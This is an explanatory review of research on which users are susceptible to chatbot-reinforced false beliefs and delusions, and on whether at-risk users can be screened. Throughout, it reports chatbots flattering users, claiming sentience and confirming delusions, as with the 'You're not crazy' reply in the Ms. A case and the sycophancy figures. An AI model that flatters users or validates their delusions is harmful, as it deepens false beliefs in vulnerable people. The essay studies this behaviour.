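In 2008, Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported that lonelier people saw more human qualities in gadgets. They also found that telling people they would probably end up alone made them more inclined to believe in non-human minds. Because the researchers decided who was told this, the result is some evidence that feeling lonely causes the effect. But that feeling was temporary, and people who have been lonely for years may react differently. Guingrich and Graziano point out that chronically lonely people can become distrustful and less interested in connecting with anyone. They cite a 2016 study by Jennifer Bartz and colleagues in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness of seeing human qualities in things.

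Guingrich and Graziano's own trial fits this. People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger effect on their relationships. But the questions about wanting company were about how people felt "right now", so they measured a temporary state rather than a personality trait. Overall, three weeks with Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or social health compared with word games.

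A much larger trial did find a change in belief. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal, by precise amounts. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Compared with people who had the colder versions, those who had the warmer ones

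- rated the AI 14.5 points closer to a friend than a tool, on a 100-point scale;
- were sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6.0 points;
- believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, by 4.9 points.

In a separate group that had only one conversation, the difference in belief a month later was 0.9 points and not significant. So repeated contact may matter, although most people still thought AI wasn't conscious. It's less clear that the emotional bond changed their minds, because the warmer versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, and participants may have believed some of what they read.

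In automated tests, the model's sycophancy score also rose with warmth, from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest (both slightly more extreme than the settings participants used). A lonely person who looks for a chatbot that behaves like a friend may therefore end up with one that agrees too readily.

Interviews and diaries suggest how attachment to a chatbot might lead people to believe what it says. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. They concluded that its personal, positive language encouraged people to trust it and to forget they were talking to a machine. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes companion users who came to treat the AI's judgements and advice as reliable. Both accounts are plausible, but they describe people who had already chosen to confide in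 a chatbot, and neither compares lonely users with others.

Neuroticism may matter as well. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey by Yingjia Huang and Jianfeng Lan of 103 Chinese users of companion apps. People higher in neuroticism or openness felt more intimacy with their chatbots, though the average level was low. Some of the eight users the researchers interviewed attributed feelings to a chatbot while knowing that it had none. The sample was small, so the result needs repeating. In Nai and colleagues' persuasion experiment, neither openness nor emotional stability made a clear difference, so the people who feel closest to a chatbot may not be the easiest to persuade.

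### Fewer people to disagree

If someone begins to suspect that their employer is bugging their phone, a friend might laugh or ask how they know. Someone without friends has to rely on their own judgement, and perhaps on a chatbot's answers.

The longest study of loneliness and conspiracy belief is consistent with this idea. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* (Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2,215 Norwegians who reported their loneliness five times between 1992, when they were about 15, and 2020. In their forties, those who had been lonelier as teenagers were more inclined to see conspiracies behind events, and so were those whose loneliness had grown more over the years. Both relationships were small (standardised coefficients of 0.11 and 0.17) but remained after the researchers accounted for depression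 and anxiety. One explanation they suggest is that lonely people lack corrective feedback. Another is that a conspiracy theory can protect a lonely person's pride by letting them blame others or see themselves as understanding what others don't.

The study measured conspiracy belief only in 2020, so it can't show whether loneliness came first, a serious limitation acknowledged in the paper. A teenager who talks constantly about secret plots, for example, may lose friends because of it.

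Bertlich and colleagues tested whether loneliness precedes belief in conspiracies or follows it, following 1,604 Germans over three surveys and 1,502 Austrians over five. People who were generally lonelier also believed more in conspiracies, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. But the study found no detectable tendency in either country for people who became lonelier than usual to believe more in conspiracies by the next survey, or for people whose belief rose to become lonelier. The German estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real effect, but the Austrian ones left little room for a large one.

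The Norwegian and German-speaking studies don't necessarily conflict. Loneliness may affect conspiracy belief only as a long-term trait, if decades of it slowly change how a person sees others but a few lonely months do not. Or something else may cause both loneliness and conspiracy belief. Mild paranoia is an obvious candidate because it makes people suspicious of plots and hard to befriend. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues didn't control for it.

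Neither study measured whether anyone had contradicted the participants. This route depends on being isolated or having nobody to confide a strange idea to, and loneliness is only a rough indicator of either. A chatbot could also provide the missing criticism. The 2024 conspiracy experiment suggests that a lonely person might hear better objections from an accurate and argumentative chatbot than from their friends.

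Most people seem to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic group expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. The differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, but the feeling of having talked enough could stop someone from getting a second opinion.

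The researchers then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal problems with one of the three kinds of chatbot, or to a control group without one. By comparison with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group

- came closer to being as willing to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family;
- were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale);
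- spent about as much time with other people;
- showed no difference in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong.

The sycophantic chatbot didn't isolate anyone in three weeks, though it made human company a little less satisfying. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of AI companions spent less time with people in person, but they measured that time only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first.

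Ibrahim and colleagues also found no sign that people with weaker social networks were more affected. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sycophancy mainly harms people with few friends. With roughly 680 people in the sycophantic and neutral groups, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between better- and worse-connected people only if it was about twice as large as the average effect.

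### Cause, result or both?

Folk and Dunn found some evidence of a loop in which feeling emotionally isolated predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more use predicted more emotional isolation after that. When they used their broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection predicted more use, but more use did not predict lower connection. They call the analyses exploratory and urge caution.

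Experiments have found mixed effects of chatbots on loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which pairing university students with another student reduced their loneliness more than pairing them with a supportive chatbot, which did no better than keeping a journal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions of the chatbot briefly lifted people's mood but made no difference to their loneliness and social connection after four weeks. A chatbot may therefore briefly relieve loneliness without changing how lonely a person generally is. Nobody yet knows how chatbots affect severely lonely people.

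To find out whether loneliness causes vulnerability, researchers would have to change how lonely people are. They could offer a befriending scheme to a random half of a group of lonely people, then randomly give some people in each half a chatbot that encourages a harmless false belief, with equal numbers going without. If loneliness were the cause, the chatbot should have less influence on people in the scheme. Such a trial might have to be very large. If each standard deviation of loneliness adds 2 points to the chatbot's effect, and the scheme lowers loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations, the effect would shrink by only 0.6 points. Detecting that would take about 140,000 people under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table.

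Finding out whether lonely people are more vulnerable at all, whatever the reason, would take far less work. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness before randomly assigning people to warmer or colder chatbots, so they could check whether the lonelier half became more convinced than the other half that AI is conscious. With about 2,000 people, they could expect to detect a difference of 5 points, which is as large as the average effect.

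## Temporary states and circumstances in reported cases of delusion

In many reported cases, a delusion took hold within days or weeks. Loneliness and schizotypy can last for years, so they can't explain by themselves why a delusion began when it did. Lost sleep, drugs, very long conversations or an unusually agreeable chatbot might explain the timing better, and case reports describe these circumstances far more often than they measure traits.

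### The stress-vulnerability model

Psychiatrists often explain the timing of psychosis with the stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, vulnerability means proneness to psychosis, which isn't the same as being easily misled in a conversation. Everyone is vulnerable to some degree, and an episode begins when vulnerability and current stress together pass a threshold. A very vulnerable person may fall ill after a small upset, while most people could get through a terrible year without becoming psychotic. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the head of the psychiatry department lists typical triggers, including a first experience with a strong drug, a break-up and a sudden loss, and the article raises the question of whether a chatbot could be another.

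To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 10, a week of very little sleep adds 4 points of stress, and long nightly conversations with an agreeable chatbot add 2.

| Person's proneness | Sleep loss only | Chatbot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 11 (episode) |
| 7 | 11 (episode) | 9 | 13 (episode) |

Sleep loss alone would have made the most prone person ill, so the chatbot could only have affected what they believed or how long the illness lasted. The person in the middle became ill only because proneness, sleep loss and the chatbot combined. Removing any one of them would have prevented the episode, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it came from a trait.

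The model is almost too flexible, because nobody can measure proneness on such a scale. If an apparently healthy person becomes delusional after talking to a chatbot, a psychiatrist can always conclude that they were more prone than they seemed. Stress and chatbot use are also linked. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night loses sleep, and someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and may talk to it more.

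### A case after sleep loss and stimulants

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had never been psychotic or manic. She had a history of depression, anxiety and ADHD, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She understood how language models work, though she had never worked with chatbots.

Ms. A began using GPT-4o when she had a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It wrote that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and wrote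 that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy."

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking rapidly, and believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions went away with treatment that included an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days. She had a second episode three months later:

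| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Long deficit, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | Had not yet started one | Had stopped after leaving hospital |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the delusion | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |

Ms. A was short of sleep and taking a stimulant both times, but Pierre and colleagues report that the second delusion arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. This suggests that by then she could become delusional without a chatbot agreeing with her. It doesn't rule out a role for GPT-4o in the first delusion, because one episode can make another more likely and the second delusion again involved her brother. Pierre and colleagues concluded from her chat logs that the chatbot had helped the first delusion to form. Ms.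 A also said she had long been prone to magical thinking, so the case fits a trait explanation too, although nobody had measured the trait before she fell ill.

Sleep loss alone could have contributed substantially to Ms. A's delusions. *ONLY IN DREAMS* (Brás, Costa and colleagues, 2022) notes that it can cause hallucinations and delusions even in healthy people. The stimulant's role is less certain. *First episode psychosis and the use of psychostimulants* (Teixeira, Martins and Carvalho, 2021) reports that ordinary doses of ADHD medicines can bring on psychosis or mania in some people, including some with no identifiable risk factors. But *Amphetamine-type stimulants in young adults with ADHD* cites a study of 221,846 young people in which the risk of new psychosis was 1.65 times as high on amphetamine as on methylphenidate, the drug Ms. A was taking. Stimulants may also act partly by keeping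 people awake, so the drug and the lost sleep may not be entirely separate causes.

Temporary causes are even more prominent in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and linked to AI, and said ChatGPT had affirmed his spiritual awakening. The report treats the chatbot as one of several factors, which seems right, since the drugs and lack of sleep could easily have made him manic without it.

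### 185 reports of harm

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, had collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. People described their own experience in 95 of the reports, and someone else, such as a relative, partner or friend, described it in the other 90. Clinicians who read and coded the reports judged that 102 of the 185 people had delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those cases (49 per cent).

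| Mentioned in the report | First-hand | Second-hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | 32.4% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Intensive chatbot use | 14.7% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| Lost sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |

The second-hand form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9 per cent are only the cases where the writer happened to mention one. The figure of 32.4 per cent therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of these people had been mentally well. The first-hand figure of 54.7 per cent is a better guide to how many of the people who reported their own harm had a diagnosis. The second-hand form did ask whether the person had withdrawn from others, which may partly explain why isolation appears in so many of those reports. It didn't ask about sleep, so lost sleep was probably more common than the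 table shows.

The 49 per cent figure for validation has the same weakness, because relatives may never have seen the conversations. The coding was also difficult. The two raters agreed in only 71 per cent of reports about whether delusions were present, before a third clinician settled disagreements.

Even perfect reports couldn't show that an earlier diagnosis is a risk factor, because researchers would also need to know how common such diagnoses are among similar users who came to no harm. In the first-hand reports, 52 people had a diagnosis and 43 had none mentioned, which gives odds of about 1.2. If 30 per cent of the unharmed users had a diagnosis, their odds would be 0.43 and the odds ratio would be 2.8. If 55 per cent did, the odds ratio would be about 1, and a diagnosis wouldn't predict harm. Many people use chatbots for emotional support, so a high figure among unharmed users is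 plausible.

A comparison group wouldn't solve the problem of self-selection. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people, of whom 300 have a diagnosis. If 20 per cent of those 300 report the harm to a support group and 7 per cent of the others do, the group receives 60 reports from people with a diagnosis and 49 from people without one. The share with a diagnosis appears to be 55 per cent instead of 30. People who already know psychiatric language, or already belong to support groups, might well be more likely to report. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning and don't claim to have measured risk or shown causation.

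### Patient records in Denmark and the United States

Medical records don't rely on people volunteering their stories, though they depend on what doctors ask and write down. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including likely misspellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

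In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That may be sensible clinical advice, but the Danish study can't show that these people are at greater risk than others, because everyone in it was a psychiatric patient. It also doesn't show that the risk is tiny, because doctors weren't routinely asking about chatbots.

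In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. The comparison groups were 17 people who had used AI for ordinary things such as finding recipes, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

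| | Chatbot made psychosis worse | Ordinary use | Delusions about AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their first psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 86% | 94% | 79% |

Only the first row differs significantly between the groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable to a chatbot in the early phase of a psychotic illness. If so, the timing of a conversation could matter more than a person's long-term history. But the groups are small, and a rough calculation puts the odds ratio between the first two at about 7, with values from about 2 to 31 compatible with the data. Doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode than about a patient who has been ill for ten years, and be more willing to record a chatbot as part of the explanation. Because every patient had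 a psychotic disorder, the study can't show what puts a healthy user at risk.

The researchers also judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Seventeen of the 28 people were in their first episode, and most of those 17 seem to have had some symptoms before the chatbot made them worse.

### How much depends on the chatbot

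The choice of chatbot may matter as well as the user's traits. One reason to think so is that, in the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o and allowed ChatGPT to draw on earlier conversations. This kind of memory could let a strange idea carry over from one conversation to the next.

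The timing is suggestive, but Morrin and colleagues point out that the number of users was also growing quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, so the update can't directly explain harm that began in July, though GPT-4o's remaining sycophancy and the new memory feature might. Because the form opened in August 2025, it probably attracted people whose troubles were recent. In the Vanderbilt records, doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period covers 23 of the roughly 40 months searched. A constant rate would have produced about 16 cases in those months, and growing use could account for the other 8.

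Simulations remove these complications by giving every chatbot the same users. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) created 30 imaginary people based on real case reports and had a language model play them in 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Each person had one version with a delusion and a matching version with only distress. When the user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some extent in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 per cent. The chatbot used was the strongest predictor of unsafe replies.

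Such a large difference with identical users is good evidence that a delusional person's experience depends heavily on which chatbot they use. But simulated people can't become ill, so the difference doesn't show how much the safer replies would protect anyone. Real conversations are also a harder test for chatbots than the 16-turn simulations. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer models the histories of real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still produced replies typical of those spirals, possibly because the histories already contained many delusional replies and a language model tends to produce more text like what it has been given.

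### How user and chatbot reinforce each other

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages had signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. The study did not compare these people with ordinary users, whose chatbots may also flatter them in most messages. It included only logs that showed delusions, and many came through the Human Line Project, so its evidence isn't entirely independent of the 185 reports.

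*The Dynamics of Delusion* used logs from 19 people, collected in much the same way, to estimate who influences whom. Its model assumes that each delusional message raises the odds of further delusional messages, and that this influence fades over later turns. There are four routes:

| Influence | Strength at first (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded | Average multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
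| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon disappears. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. The chatbot's own earlier output has the strongest influence over a whole conversation, roughly tripling the odds that its next message will endorse a delusion. So a user might propose a wild theory, begin to doubt it an hour later, and find the chatbot still building on it.

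The chatbot's initial effect on users also varied between people, with an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.62. If the effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of users lie between 0.63 and 1.87, a threefold range. The user's effect on the chatbot varied more in absolute terms, as the paper emphasises, but slightly less relative to its average. The study covered 19 people, all of whom had delusional conversations, so this only hints that some people are more easily influenced than others. Nobody had measured their traits, so the differences could equally reflect sleep, mood or the chatbot they used.

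The logs also can't prove that the chatbots caused the users' delusions. Someone whose mania is worsening may send stranger messages each hour and get stranger replies, so the replies will seem to predict what the person writes next. The model accounts for the person's earlier delusional messages, but not for changes in their mental state that don't show up in the messages.

### Existing illness, or a new one?

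Some psychiatrists suspect that chatbots mostly reveal illness that was already present or developing. Patients have built delusions around new technology for over a century, including imaginary influencing machines, radio and television. Many cases would also occur by coincidence. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and found that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would have developed one within a year even if chatbots were harmless. Intensive use may itself be an early symptom, and Ms. A's doctors are trying to determine from chat logs which came first, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

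The best evidence for the other view comes from people with no known history of mental illness. Danish psychiatrists have described one such man, in his twenties, who also had no family history of it and did not use drugs. He gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. The chatbot kept confirming these beliefs, even while he was in hospital. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, though his family had noticed him sleeping less on one trip. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time, and both he and the psychiatrists believe the episode wouldn't have happened without ChatGPT.

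That judgement is reasonable, because a reader can follow in the log how the delusion grew out of the conversations. But no one has a history of psychosis or mania before their first episode, which often comes in early adulthood. He was also under strain from his thesis and serious illness in his family. The case makes it hard to believe that chatbots only affect people with a recorded illness, but it can't show that he would have stayed well without the chatbot.

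A chatbot could also prolong an illness it didn't start. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He improved little on medication while spending more and more evenings alone with a chatbot. Doctors could miss this effect if they ask only what caused the first symptoms.

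Psychiatrists also disagree about whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments. A recognised category could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition and help regulators count cases, as they do with side effects of medicines. The cases also have unusual features, since a chatbot can help to write a delusion in a way that a television can't. On the other hand, existing diagnoses already cover short psychotic episodes, and doctors can record a chatbot as a trigger. Most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking common in psychosis. The label could also distract from mania or emotional dependence, and it may add to stigma.

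The hardest problem is that the term "AI psychosis" implies a cause. Au Yeung and colleagues and Joseph Pierre, one of Ms. A's doctors, prefer "AI-associated psychosis" for this reason. Doctors could almost never make a diagnosis that required proof that the chatbot had caused the illness, but one that required only heavy chatbot use before the symptoms began would include many people who would have become ill anyway.

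## Whether at-risk users can be identified

Doctors usually learn about a chatbot's part in a delusion once the patient is already ill. To prevent such cases, a company would have to identify at-risk users beforehand among hundreds of millions who will mostly come to no harm. It could use questionnaires, infer traits from what users write, or monitor conversations for signs of trouble. Questionnaires and inferred traits are too inaccurate to identify individuals. Monitoring conversations looks more promising, but OpenAI, which does it, hasn't published how often its system is wrong.

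### From a correlation to a list of people

Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with belief change and both are normally distributed. (In the experiments with a dishonest adviser, the correlation for need for cognition was a little under 0.1.) If a company measures the trait in 1,000 users and picks the 100 highest scorers, about 17 of them will be among the 100 users whose beliefs a chatbot would change most. Picking 100 users at random would find 10 on average.

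| Correlation between trait and belief change | Of 100 people in the top tenth on the trait, number in the top tenth on belief change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 32 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the company's list contains 70 per cent more susceptible people than a random list would, which might be useful for recruiting them for a study. It is a poor list of individuals to protect, because it includes 83 people who don't belong on it and leaves out 83 who do. Even with a correlation of 0.5, which would be extraordinary for a personality trait, two-thirds of the people on the list wouldn't belong there.

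### Rare conditions and false alarms

The top tenth is easy to screen for because, by definition, it includes one person in ten. Delusions are much rarer, which makes them harder to screen for.

Three figures describe a screening test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, which is what anyone acting on a flag needs to know. If a share *p* of people have the condition,

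positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Using that rate as an illustration, a million users would include 700 such people. A test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, which would be respectable in psychiatry, would flag 560 of them, along with 99,930 of the other 999,300 users.

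| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 560 | 99,930 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 560 | 9,993 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 560 | 999 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 560 | 100 | 85% |

The test misses 140 people in every row. Even when it wrongly flags only one healthy person in a thousand, most of its flags are false.

A second check on everyone flagged would reduce false alarms. If it had 80 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 31 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would miss 252 of the 700 people, up from 140 with the first test alone. If clinicians did the second check, they would have to assess about 100,000 people for every million users, or 80 million people across the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in 2025.

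The figure of 0.07 per cent is the share of ChatGPT users whose messages looked worrying during one week. It doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made psychotic, since some of those users were ill long before they opened the app and some may not be ill at all. It also leaves out people who are delusional but don't write about it, and people who are well now but will become ill later. A preventive test would need to find this last group. Au Yeung and colleagues add that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the estimate, and that it can't separate psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI.

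The estimate also comes from a detector, so it has the same problem as the tests in the table. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detector caught 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 0.07 per cent of users when the true rate was only 0.025 per cent. A detector that missed most cases and raised few false alarms would underestimate the rate. OpenAI gives no error rates and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

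### Questionnaires

Short questionnaires for psychosis risk have the best evidence, because psychiatrists have checked them against clinical interviews. The 16-item Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-16) asks people about experiences such as hearing unusual sounds or feeling that others are watching them. Ising, Veling and colleagues developed it with 3,533 young adults who had come to mental health services in The Hague for problems other than psychosis (*The Validity of the 16-Item Version of the Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-16)*, 2012). A score of 6 or more identified people who were at high risk of psychosis or already psychotic, with sensitivity and specificity both at 87 per cent. About 44 per cent of the people flagged were in one of these two groups.

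Those figures imply that roughly one in ten of these patients had the condition. Chatbot users are more like the general population, and the test does worse among people who haven't asked for help. McDonald, Christoforidou and colleagues (2018), in *Using Online Screening in the General Population to Detect Participants*, put the test on a website and advertised it in Glasgow and Edinburgh through emails, posters and doctors' letters. Of the roughly 2,300 people who completed it, 52 per cent scored 6 or more. Among those interviewed, specificity was 44 per cent and 29 per cent of positive results were correct. Loch, Ara and colleagues (2025), in *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis*, had interviewers ask the questions in São Paulo and found that a cut-off of 8 worked best.

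Loch and colleagues cite a review that puts clinical high risk at only 1.7 per cent of people in community settings. The last column of this table applies that rate to the accuracy each study reported:

| Who took the PQ-16 | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that would be right at a rate of 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in The Hague (Ising and colleagues) | 6 | 87% | 87% | 10% |
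| Mostly the public in Scotland, online (McDonald and colleagues) | 6 | 81% | 44% | 2% |
| The public in São Paulo (Loch and colleagues) | 8 | 87% | 54% | 3% |

The Scottish and Brazilian figures are rough because both teams interviewed many high scorers but few low scorers. Savill, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Psychosis risk screening in different populations using the Prodromal Questionnaire* that this overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. Correcting for it probably wouldn't make the test accurate enough, because if more than half of the people who answer online score above the cut-off and few of them are at risk, specificity can't be much above 50 per cent.

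Savill and colleagues recommend higher cut-offs where risk is rarer. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more people who are at risk. In Scotland, moving it from 6 to 7 raised specificity from 44 to 55 per cent and lowered sensitivity from 81 to 73 per cent. *Cortical Complexity in People at Ultra-High-Risk for Psychosis Moderated by Childhood Trauma* reports a specificity of 73 per cent and a sensitivity of 68 per cent for a cut-off of 9 among Chinese college students. At a prevalence of 1.7 per cent, about 4 per cent of the people flagged would be correctly identified.

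Measuring how distressing people find their experiences might help, but the evidence conflicts. Savill and colleagues found some signs that this reduces false alarms. In São Paulo, the distress score did worse than a symptom count, perhaps because people who are losing touch with reality don't always find it distressing.

Buck and Maheux used a related 21-item questionnaire and placed 28 per cent of the young Americans they surveyed, or 267 people, at elevated risk. Loch and colleagues assumed that 7 per cent of people aged 18 to 35 are at clinical high risk, which is on the high side. If that rate held for the Americans, at least three-quarters of the elevated-risk group would not meet the criteria in an interview. Buck and Maheux don't claim otherwise, and their comparison between groups can still be informative, but the questionnaire would be a bad way to decide whom to restrict or warn.

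False alarms are more common in some groups than in others. In *Evaluating the Prodromal Questionnaire-16 for Screening and Prediction of Psychosis*, Basic, Begeer and Ziermans (2026) gave the PQ-16 to 1,686 autistic people in the Netherlands, nearly all of them adults, and 34 per cent reached the cut-off score of 6. They most often agreed with items about being distracted by distant sounds and having thoughts so strong that they could almost hear them, which may describe how some autistic people experience the world. The researchers followed 361 of them for a year. Five reported a new diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and all five had reached the cut-off, but so had 153 others who reported no such diagnosis.

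Even a correct flag on the PQ-16 only means that a clinician would agree the person is at high risk of psychosis, and most such people don't develop a psychotic disorder within three years. Nobody has tested whether the questionnaire predicts who a chatbot will harm. A company would also have to persuade users to answer it honestly, including those with paranoid beliefs about the company.

### Inferring traits from what people write

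A company that holds someone's messages could have a language model estimate their traits from those messages instead of using a questionnaire. Researchers have mostly tested this with the Big Five, and the results vary a lot with the kind of text.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent events in their lives. For whole traits, the highest correlation between a model's estimates and people's own questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Some correlations were negative. When the researchers ran one model three times on the same transcripts, it gave nearly the same scores each time, and a company could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. However, the questionnaire had only two items per trait, so no method could have matched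 it very closely.

Models assess personality better when they can ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot held 20 short guided conversations with each participant, asking, for example, about a recent mistake and how they had handled it. Its scores correlated with a 50-item questionnaire at between 0.38 (agreeableness) and 0.58 (extraversion). But only 33 people took part, so the true value for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. Stronger evidence that models can assess personality comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), in which seven commercial models scored people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between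 people's self-ratings and others' ratings of them, and averaging the seven models' scores worked best.

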